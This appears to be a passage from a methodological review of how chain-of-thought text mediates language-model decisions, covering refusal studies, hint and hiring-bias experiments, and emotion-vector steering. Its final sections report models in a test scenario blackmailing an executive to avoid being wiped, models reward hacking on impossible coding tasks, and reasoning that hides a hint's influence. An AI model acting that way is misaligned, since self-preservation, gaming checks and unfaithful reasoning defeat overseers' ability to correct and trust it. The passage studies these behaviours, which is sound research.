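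In the study by Jiang and colleagues, both less and more reasoning made the models safer than they normally are. A single "effect of length" can't describe this result, because each method also changes what the reasoning contains. Cutting the reasoning short removes its later points. An instruction to be brief may produce a summary of all the points or an immediate decision. The word "Wait" can lead the model to reconsider. Like the planning and objections in the section on experimental designs, these different kinds of reasoning are different versions of the mediator.

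*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that switching reasoning off in Qwen3 inserts an empty reasoning block, and that the model has been trained to answer directly after such a block. The switch selects between two trained behaviours, so the difference between them could come from training rather than from the missing reasoning text.

Effort settings may also fail to change how long a model reasons. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 reasoning budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. When the model wrote its first programs, the median total was 17,800 tokens with the large budget and 18,600 with the small one. A typical step took only about 400 tokens, so neither limit had any effect. A study that reported only the budgets would have concluded that reasoning length makes no difference.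 *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) urges providers to specify what each effort level controls.

The content of a model's reasoning can matter a great deal, even when researchers add very little text. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a short safety statement at the start of the reasoning raised refusal of unsafe requests by up to 40 percentage points in DeepSeek-R1 models. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) directly compares the content and amount of reasoning in a decision-making test. Inserting reasoning that put protection first made the protective choice more likely, but higher effort settings had no consistent effect across models.

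The results also depend on whether the judge sees the reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that, when judged by its final answers, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget. When they judged only the reasoning text, safety scores fell by 20–40% as budgets grew. Some of this decline occurs because longer texts have more chances to include harmful content. If every token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of introducing harmful content, a text of 100 tokens would contain some about 1% of the time, and a text of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time. Harmful reasoning matters if users can read it, but including the reasoning in the safety score makes the mediator part of the outcome.

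### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether reasoning has much influence on refusal. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal. The models complied with between 26.5% and 86.9% of the harmful prompts, so there was room for reasoning to improve their decisions.

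In the first experiment, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the final decision from the model's activations at the first token of the reasoning. They enlarged the harmless set to 6,750 prompts and tested the classifier on prompts held out from training. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refusal receives a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliance. The AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and the set of prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, before the model had written anything.

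The second experiment tested how much the answer could still vary once part of the reasoning was fixed. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight reasoning texts and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q is the share of refusals among these eight, their measure of variation is the average of

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 if all eight answers agree, 0.44 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. Its average was already below 0.2 when the reasoning was cut off after 20%, and it fell further with later cuts.

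Next, they ran each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set. The changes made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more compliant and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse. No model became better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

Finally, Ri and colleagues looked for apparent deliberation in four reasoning texts for each of 500 prompts. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15–34% of the texts switched from one side to the other. For each switch, the researchers cut the text just before and just after it and sampled 100 answers at each point. The answers did not change significantly in 71–92% of switches. About 74% of switches occurred when the decision was already settled, meaning that at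 least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch agreed. When a switch did have a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction the text suggested 87–98% of the time.

From these results, Ri and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly completes a decision that the model has already reached, and rarely revises it.

### What early prediction leaves open

The classifier could be this accurate even if reasoning had a large influence on the outcome for some prompts. Suppose a model always refuses 30 of 100 prompts and always complies with another 30. For the remaining 40, the outcome depends entirely on the reasoning the model writes, and half of them end in refusal. A classifier that recognises these three groups but has no information about the reasoning would have an AUROC of 0.92, well within the range that Ri and colleagues found. An outcome can also be predictable early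 and still depend on later steps. If a prompt reliably leads to reasoning that causes refusal, the refusal will be predictable from the prompt even though the reasoning transmits the effect.

The experiment with fixed beginnings has a similar limitation, because fixing the first 20% of a text fixes its content as well as its length. Let q̄ be the average of q over the eight reasoning texts for one prompt. Then

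4q̄(1 − q̄) = average of 4q(1 − q) + 4 × variance of q

The left side is the total variation in the answers to that prompt. The first term on the right is the variation that remains once the beginning of the reasoning text is fixed, and the second is the variation between beginnings. If four beginnings always lead to refusal and the other four always to compliance, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. By the measure of Ri and colleagues, the decision would then seem settled, although the beginning of the reasoning text would account for all of the variation.

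The measure can also miss a complete reversal. If all eight answers are refusals after 20% of the reasoning and all eight are compliant after 80%, the variation is zero at both points. Ri and colleagues sampled final answers directly from each cut, without letting the model continue its reasoning first, so they measured what the model would answer if it stopped there. Their comparison of different cuts suggests that some decisions change later, since most models complied more often when more of their reasoning was kept.

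The analysis of switches comes closer to testing the effect of later text because it compares answers before and after a particular passage, but it may still underestimate that effect. With 100 answers on each side, a refusal rate of 50% has to change by about 14 percentage points for a standard test to show a significant difference. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences, and a wrong label can make a switch appear where none occurred.

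Other evidence shows that reasoning text can affect the decision to refuse. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a DeepSeek-R1 model's activations away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original reasoning and 70% when they removed it. Ri and colleagues themselves tested a defence that starts the reasoning with "Let's think about safety first". In Olmo, this lowered harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7%, and inserting reminders during the reasoning lowered it to 32.5%. Both methods also more than doubled wrongful refusals of harmless prompts, from 21.2% to 49.1% and 44.9% respectively. The inserted text strongly affected the decision without making the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

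Mao and colleagues' results seem to contradict the idea that the model decides early whether to comply. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning and then answered anyway. In most of these, it reasoned that adding a warning would be enough. But they only classified the text, so the model may already have been going to comply when it mentioned the risk. Cutting off the reasoning right after the model recognises the risk, and sampling answers from there, would help to decide between the two accounts. Frequent refusals would show that later reasoning overturned a safer decision.

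On these prompts, the reasoning of these four models rarely changes the majority decision and does not consistently improve their judgement. This is the best-supported conclusion, and it is narrower than either of the original views. The results do not show that reasoning text has no effect on refusal, and they provide little evidence about the effect of length, because the main experiments never varied length while keeping the content the same.

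### Separating length from content

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a useful starting point. In a study of when a model should intervene, the researchers compared decisions after the full reasoning, after reasoning cut off halfway, and after reasoning in which neutral text of equal length replaced the missing half. They found a modest effect of the content. Adding two rewritten versions would make it possible to measure the effect of length as well. For a natural reasoning text of 1,000 words, the versions would be:

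| Version | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 words | All points |
| Condensed | 500 words | All points |
| Expanded | 2,000 words | All points |
| Cut off | 500 words | First half only |
| Cut off and padded | 1,000 words | First half and neutral text |

The model would write many final answers after each version. Comparing the condensed and expanded versions, both produced by the same rewriter, would show the effect of length when the points are the same. Comparing the original with the padded version would show the effect of content at equal length. The difference between the last two versions would show whether adding irrelevant words matters.

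Researchers would have to check that the rewriting preserved every point and how strongly each one favoured refusal. Judges should see only the final answers. Researchers should include both clear and ambiguous requests, harmful and harmless, and compare only answers to the same request. Without harmless requests, they could mistake a general increase in refusals for better judgement.

Rewritten reasoning may affect a model differently from reasoning it writes itself, so the study also needs natural variation in length. Researchers could run each request several hundred times and compare runs whose reasoning covers the same points at different lengths. They could also vary the effort setting and record how long the reasoning was in each run.

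Researchers can then compare the three estimates for the same increase in length. Suppose 1,000 extra words raise harmful compliance by 2 points in the rewritten texts and by 3 points in the matched natural runs, but by 15 points when a higher effort setting produces them. Length would then explain little of the effect of effort, and researchers should look for differences in what the model writes at high effort. If all three methods gave about 15 points, the claim that longer reasoning weakens refusal would have much stronger support than any current study provides.

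## Hints and applicant identity: influence carried by reasoning text

Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the remark "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". A model that usually answers A now often answers B, but its reasoning text never mentions the professor. X is whether the hint is present, M is the complete reasoning text rather than its length, and Y is 1 if the model gives the hinted answer.

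Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, review the history of such experiments. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used features of the prompt to bias models towards particular answers. They argued that the models' explanations were systematically unfaithful, meaning that they did not reflect how the models reached their answers. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues corrupted the reasoning text itself, for example by replacing it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models with hints and warned against relying on reasoning text alone to monitor them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed standard for measuring faithfulness.

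Reasoning text can carry a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead a model to recall facts that favour B and leave out those that favour A. The text would then be an ordinary argument for B, which could lead the same model to B even without the hint. Conversely, a model could mention the professor in passing and still reach its answer in a way that doesn't depend on the text.

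### Moving reasoning into a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested this by transplanting reasoning from one prompt to another. They used a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family and exam questions from the MMLU benchmark:

1. Run each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. Keep 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points.
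2. For each question, pick by hand one reasoning text that the model wrote under the hint, that led to the hinted answer and that did not mention the hint.
3. Place the first sentence of this text after the question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

If Mₖ stands for the first k sentences of the reasoning, the runs correspond to these potential outcomes:

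| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning | Potential outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | The model's own | Y(0, M(0)) |
| Yes | The model's own | Y(1, M(1)) |
| No | First k sentences from a hinted run, then the model's own | Y(0, Mₖ(1)) |
| No | All sentences from a hinted run | Y(0, M(1)) |
| Yes | All sentences from an unhinted run | Y(1, M(0)), not part of the experiment |

NIE(0) is the average difference between Y(0, M(1)) and Y(0, M(0)).

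The model gave the hinted answer more often as Macar and colleagues transplanted more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual rather than a jump at one sentence. Without the hint, the model mostly did not turn back, as it could have done if the transplanted reasoning had been blatantly bad. The researchers call this pattern "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across all their runs, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common when the prompt contained a hint.

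The end of each curve is less informative than the middle because a complete reasoning text often states its answer in the last sentences. A model that copies this statement will give the hinted answer regardless of the earlier reasoning. The mediator then contains the outcome, as it does when the mediator is the opening words of a refusal.

### Texts chosen for their answer

Every transplanted text had already led to the hinted answer, which makes the effect look larger than the average effect. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer, B, in 20% of runs without the hint and 40% with it, and the reasoning text fully determines the answer. Transplanting a random sample of hinted texts would produce B 40% of the time, so NIE(0) is 20 points. Transplanting only texts that ended in B would produce B every time, so the effect would appear to be 80 points.

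A rising curve would appear even if the hint did nothing. If researchers took an unhinted run that reached B by chance, cut it after each sentence and continued it from each cut without a hint, the share of B answers would still climb from 20% to 100%. The experiment shows that reasoning which never mentions a hint can lead an unhinted model to the hinted answer, but it does not measure how much of the hint's average effect occurs through such reasoning.

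Researchers could fix this by generating a new batch of reasoning texts under the hint for each question, keeping all of them regardless of their answers, and transplanting each one. The average outcome would estimate E[Y(0, M(1))]. Doing the same with a batch of unhinted texts would provide the baseline at every cutting point. The runs don't need to share random draws, because the mediator is the complete text.

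Texts that mention the professor carry the hint into the new prompt. Dropping them would mean selecting on a post-treatment variable, so researchers should report the average over all texts and separately show the contribution of those that don't mention the professor.

Using a new batch of runs to measure effects also guards against selecting questions where an effect appeared by chance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that with 100 runs per condition, a prompt feature with no effect can appear to raise an answer's frequency by 8 percentage points or more up to 14% of the time. With 1,000 runs, this happens at most 0.02% of the time. In their experiments, they used one batch of runs to select cases and another to measure the effects.

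### Different hints take different routes

Zaman and Srivastava estimated both NDE(0) and NIE(0) by exchanging reasoning between the hinted and unhinted prompts. The outcome was the probability that the model assigned to the hinted option.

The first experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. But for hints from a professor, the indirect effect through reasoning that didn't mention the hint was distinguishable from zero for every model and data set. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the prompt gave the answer in a metadata tag, and smaller when black squares marked the answer. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the text written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Readers therefore can't infer the size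 or direction of the indirect effect from the reasoning's failure to mention a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of six types of hint, suggests that its more explicit wording may increase both the influence of hints and how often models disclose them.

Identifying texts that don't mention the hint is error-prone. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures would fit a sample of 100 texts in which 16 mention the hint and the judge finds 5 of them, misses 11 and wrongly flags 9 others. About 13% of the texts it did not flag would then mention the hint. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on texts without any hint-related words and reached the same conclusions, but that check did not cover the direct and indirect effects.

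They also asked whether a text that doesn't mention the hint might only be incomplete. When they sampled Gemma 3 4B 16 times under the professor hint, the chance that at least one text mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They see this as evidence that many texts that omit the hint are incomplete rather than misrepresenting the reasoning. But if each run independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 runs would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but it doesn't show that the hint influenced the texts that omit it in the same way as those that mention it.

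### Adding the influence after the reasoning

Transplanting the text into the unhinted prompt measures NIE(0), which can be large even if the model did not need the text. If the hint alone is enough to produce B, NIE(1) could be zero, as in the invented refusal network. Researchers need Y(1, M(0)) to detect this.

Bürger and colleagues ran that reverse test on a medical task. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about a patient. For one fact at a time, the researchers compared the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact (p₁) and without it (p₀), and computed

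R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 20%, and under the researchers' assumptions the fact influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. In the cases they analysed, R averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a note on whether there was a query about the hormone thyroxine. The model almost never used either fact as an argument in its reasoning. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so the reasoning text was not just a justification for an answer the model could already give.

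The reverse test used reasoning that the model had written without the fact. The researchers found the earliest of 20 points after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed, added the fact to the prompt, and recorded the new answer probabilities. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. If these figures also hold for the final answer, the remaining 93% and 86% passed through the reasoning, although the text did not reveal this influence.

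This test also separates two easily confused mediators, the words of the reasoning and the activations the model computes from them. When a model processes old reasoning after a changed prompt, it recomputes these activations, which can then carry information from the new prompt. Bürger and colleagues prevented this by reusing the stored activations. When they kept only the words fixed, the direct effect rose to 22% for the thyroxine query and stayed nearly the same for sex, at 8%. The distinction matters for claims about the model's computation while it reasons, which concern the activations as well as the words that a human reader could examine.

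The percentages depend on where the researchers added the fact. A fact added after the model has settled on an answer may be unlikely to change it, even if it could have done so directly a few sentences earlier. The estimate of the direct effect may therefore be too low. The estimates also come from one model and one diagnosis, with 13 patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query.

### A regression on hiring decisions

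Macar and colleagues also studied hiring, with a design that gives weaker evidence of mediation. Qwen3-8B was asked to decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They used eight résumés on which its decisions varied, and changed the name on each to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each combination of résumé and name, then clustered similar sentences, such as remarks that the applicant was overqualified.

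For each résumé, a regression predicted the decision from the name (a Black woman's or a White man's) and from 16 variables that recorded which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning text. On average, the sentences accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two names. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. The paper describes 32 clusters per résumé but only 16 mediators, so it is unclear how the researchers defined the mediator.

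The researchers assigned the names, but the model wrote the sentences, so the 77.5% figure depends on sequential ignorability. If the mediator were the complete text, this condition would hold by construction, because the decision depends only on the prompt, the text and an independent random draw. But long texts almost never recur word for word, so a regression cannot use them as mediator values. The 16 variables used instead leave out most of what a text contains. Suppose an early remark that the applicant wants to work with children leads the model to write less about technical skills and also to reject the applicant. If none of the variables records this remark, the regression attributes the remark's effect to the lack of sentences about skills. The name may also influence whether the remark appears, in which case even recording the remark would not identify the natural effects of the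 other sentences.

Sentences that nearly state the decision can inflate the share further. In an invented example, a Black woman's name raises the interview rate from 40% to 50% through activations alone. The model then writes "So maybe yes" in 95% of the runs that will end in an interview and in 5% of the others. A regression attributes about 8 of the 10 points to this sentence, even though deleting it would not change any decision.

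Macar and colleagues note that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has a minuscule effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the decision. They measured each sentence's effect by resampling the rest of the reasoning from that sentence and comparing the interview rates before and after it. For one résumé, the interview rate fell by 1.1 points after "So maybe yes". For another, it rose by 7.5 points after a sentence saying that the question was whether to interview the applicant.

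Sentences that raised the interview rate were somewhat more common for Black women than for White men (correlation 0.25). This is better evidence that the reasoning transmits part of the name's effect, but it does not show how large that part is.

### A transplant for the résumés

To measure the share directly, researchers could generate fresh reasoning for each résumé under both names and replace names and pronouns in the texts with neutral words. They would cut each text before the first sentence that states or nearly states a decision, insert it under both names, and let the model finish. The interview rates might look like this:

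| Name in the prompt | Reasoning written for the White man's name | Reasoning written for the Black woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| White man's | 40% | 46% |
| Black woman's | 43% | 50% |

With the White man's name as X = 0, NIE(0) is 6 points and NIE(1) is 7, out of a total effect of 10, so the reasoning before the cut would carry 60% or 70% of the effect, depending on the reference value. If the upper right figure were 41%, NIE(0) would be only 1 point, and a regression share of 77.5% would greatly overstate the text's role when the prompt contains the White man's name.

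Any effect the name has after the cut counts as direct, even if it passes through later reasoning. Researchers should therefore report results for several cutting points. They should also reinsert each neutral text under its original name to check that removing names and pronouns does not itself change the decisions.

### Models that repair edited reasoning

Edits to reasoning can have small effects because the model corrects them. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They edited each model's own reasoning at five points in seven ways, including a wrong step, a false fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia. In most cases, at least five of eight continuations still reached the correct answer.

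A small effect from such an edit is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its reasoning, just as a small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component does nothing. The models often responded to a strange insertion with "Wait" and returned to the problem. Von Recum and colleagues inserted the start of an unrelated line of reasoning early in a logic problem, then added "Wait" themselves. Adding "Wait" raised the share of problems with a correct majority by 20.5 points. Adding it after a false fact at the same point raised the share by only about 1 point.

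This suggests that a hint may nudge reasoning by making the model write "Wait" less often, so that it misses chances to correct a biased argument. The 30% difference alone can't establish this, since a model might also write "Wait" less often when its argument seems to be going well. To test the explanation, researchers could add "Wait" at random points in transplanted texts, both hinted and unhinted, and see whether the hinted answers become less common.

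Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the content. It also reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% in unedited reasoning to 7% in the rewritten part, and the models continued in the same confident style. When a transplant uses rewritten text, for instance to remove signs of an applicant's identity, the rewrite should therefore change as few words as possible.

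### When the answer no longer depends on the text

Some of a reasoning text may come too late to affect the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after each sentence and forced them to answer immediately. The models' confidence in their final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average nearer the middle of the text than the end. The jump came after 43% to 68% of the text in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model.

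They then changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the model could still read the intact earlier part when the changes came after the jump. When they came before it, the researchers removed all later text, so the model had no chance to correct the numbers.

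The sudden jumps are consistent with the gradual rise in the hint experiment because the two studies measured different things. Scalena and colleagues tested what the model would answer immediately, while Macar and colleagues let it continue reasoning. Halfway through a calculation, a model might have a 5% chance of guessing the result but an 80% chance of reaching it if it continues.

How early an answer settles also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, and could read the final answer from activations long before the text revealed it, especially on easy MMLU questions. The models showed more signs of real deliberation on difficult science questions. Since the hint experiment used MMLU questions, the model may already have settled on an answer before it wrote some of the transplanted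 sentences. Those sentences can still influence the answer in a new run where the model has not yet settled on one.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked inside the network for signs that answers bypass the reasoning text. One layer at a time, they replaced activations at the positions of the reasoning text with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell. They compared this drop with the drop from replacing the same number of randomly chosen other positions. Their index runs from 0, where the reasoning positions matter no more than the others, to 1. Averaged over layers, it was 0.08 for a small Phi-4 model trained to reason, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and 0 for Qwen3-4B.

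A score near zero does not prove that a model bypassed its reasoning. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge, earlier layers may have copied the relevant information to other positions, where the replacement cannot remove it. Qwen3-8B is also the model in which most of the effect of a patient's sex seemed to pass through the reasoning. Either the different tasks or the different interventions could explain these conflicting results. Running both tests on the same questions and model would show which explanation is right.

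## Blackmail in a test scenario: stated motives and emotion vectors

In the hint and résumé studies, researchers tested whether reasoning text can carry an influence that the text doesn't mention. Conversely, a model may state a motive that has little effect on what it does. Researchers have looked for this in a test that Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025.

In this test, a language model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. In the version Macar and colleagues adapted for their experiments, Alex learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and install another system. Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is the only person who can still stop this, and other emails reveal that he is having an affair. It is 4:53 p.m. and the other managers are in a meeting. The model can reason in a private scratchpad and send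 emails.

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The models may blackmail Johnson to preserve themselves. As a mediation claim, X is the threat of being wiped, M is a motive to survive, and Y is blackmail. But other motives also fit this behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) quotes a run in which Alex, whose goal is to serve American interests, argues that a wipe would end its ability to do so. Survival is then a means to an assigned goal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also suspect that models treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continue it the way such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

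Researchers have tested two possible mediators of the threat's effect: what the model writes about its survival and a pattern in its activations associated with desperation.

### Removing a stated motive

Macar and colleagues studied the written motive in four reasoning models: a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail. They then resampled from every sentence, letting the model write 100 new continuations from that point. A judge model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the shutdown.

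Another model labelled each sentence by its function. One function is self-preservation, as in "My primary goal is survival." Others are identifying leverage, such as Johnson's affair, and making a plan, such as threatening to expose it.

Deleting a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured each sentence's resilience:

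1. Cut the text before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one, by comparing numerical representations of the sentences.
3. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the idea has returned. Cut the text there and resample again.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, and count how many rounds the idea survived.

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models. The idea disappeared after about one to four rounds.

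To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers compared the outcomes after the sentence with the outcomes of continuations in which its idea never appeared. They expressed the difference as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

Here a runs over the possible outcomes, P is their distribution without the idea, and Q is their distribution with the sentence in place. The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, and removing an idea lowered the blackmail rate from 50% to 20%, the divergence would be 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

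For self-preservation sentences, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which corresponds to a 50% blackmail rate changing by 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that statements about survival mostly rationalise the blackmail, and that the decision comes from recognising leverage and making a plan.

Chance alone would often produce higher values than those reported for self-preservation. If a sentence had no effect and the true blackmail rate was 50%, the average divergence between two sets of 100 runs would still be about 0.01. Values of 0.001 to 0.003 could arise if nearly all continuations ended the same way, or if the researchers pooled runs before comparing them. In the first case, blackmail may already have been almost certain by the time the model mentioned survival. Reporting the blackmail rate with and without each idea, with confidence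 intervals, would show which explanation is right. It would also show the direction of each effect, which a KL divergence does not.

### How selection affects the comparison

The importance measure keeps only continuations in which the deleted idea stays absent. This is selection on a post-treatment variable, and it can make planning sentences look more important than they are. Suppose half of all continuations end in blackmail whether or not a particular planning sentence is present, but the model always writes some plan before blackmailing. Keeping only continuations without a plan excludes every case of blackmail, so the measured rate falls from 50% to zero even though deleting the sentence did not affect how often the model blackmails.

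The selection of reasoning texts has a similar effect. As with the transplanted hint texts, the researchers chose every text for its outcome, so the blackmail rate had to rise to nearly 100% somewhere in each one, and some sentences will look important even by chance. This makes the result for planning less convincing but the result for self-preservation somewhat more convincing, because the self-preservation sentences contributed so little to the rise.

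But the selection also leaves out texts that ended without blackmail. Macar and colleagues inserted self-preservation sentences at various points and found almost no change in the blackmail rate. If the texts were already heading for blackmail, another argument for it could raise the rate only slightly. Inserting the same sentences into texts that usually lead to an honest email would be a better test.

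Even a clear null result for sentences about survival would not rule out a survival motive. One of the researchers' examples of a planning sentence proposes exposing the affair unless Johnson "cancels the wipe". This plan already includes the aim of avoiding the wipe, so a separate sentence about survival may add nothing. The motive could also exist in the activations. If the emails produce an internal state that makes both blackmail and remarks about survival more likely, the model would compute that state from the emails again even after a remark was deleted.

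Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot settle whether such a state exists. They still consider the result informative, because a model in a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to reason about them. That argument is stronger for plans than for motives. A model may need to write out whom to email and what to threaten, but not necessarily its motive for avoiding a wipe.

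### Sentences a model would and would not write itself

Macar and colleagues also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. They call such edits off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to write them at that point. For on-policy edits, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

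Off-policy edits had effects near zero on average, while on-policy edits had larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The researchers think models treat unexpected sentences as errors and return to their earlier line of thought, as the models von Recum and colleagues tested often did after strange insertions.

The model's immediate reactions to the edits differed less than the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of on-policy ones, but it changed its plan about equally often in response to each (64.7% and 67.4%). On mathematics problems, it ignored on-policy sentences more often than handwritten ones (32.3% against 9.2%), so the advantage of on-policy edits may depend on the task.

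The difference in effect must come from the wording or content of the edits, because a language model computes its next words from the text in front of it, and an identical sentence in an identical place has the same effect whoever wrote it. A handwritten example reads "Actually, I'm not sure about this," while an on-policy one, "However, that's speculative," responds to the idea just before it. Even if both express doubt, they are different versions of the mediator. When the researchers let an AI agent choose insertions using the model's word probabilities, the insertions were still less effective than on-policy sentences, which suggests that likely wording is not enough. Comparing two sentences that raise the same specific objection, one typical of the model and one not, would show how much style matters.

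For the mediation question, on-policy edits are the better choice, because they show how the model responds to sentences it actually tends to write.

### Vectors for 171 emotions

An internal state is harder to find than a sentence, because researchers first have to decide which activations represent it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who feels that emotion. They then ran the model on these stories and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each average they subtracted the mean across all emotions, and they removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The resulting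 direction for each emotion is called an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the reported dose rises to dangerous levels. The vectors follow whatever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including the emotions of users and fictional characters, rather than continuously tracking an emotional state of the assistant.

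To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64. They summarised its choices as Elo scores, where the gap between two activities' scores gives the probability that the model chooses one over the other. An activity's score correlated positively with how strongly it activated the "blissful" vector (0.71) and negatively with how strongly it activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

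The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a model that had liked two activities equally would then choose the steered one 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% of the time with "hostile".

They repeated this with 35 vectors. The vectors that correlated more strongly with preferences also had larger steering effects in the same direction (correlation 0.85). This would be surprising if the vectors were unrelated to the model's ordinary preferences. But it doesn't show how much of an activity's appeal passes through any one vector, because the researchers chose how much of the vector to add when steering.

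### Steering towards desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

They also tested reward hacking, which is passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of solving the task. The model received programming tasks with requirements it could not meet without cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once its solution passed the tests. As with blackmail, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it.

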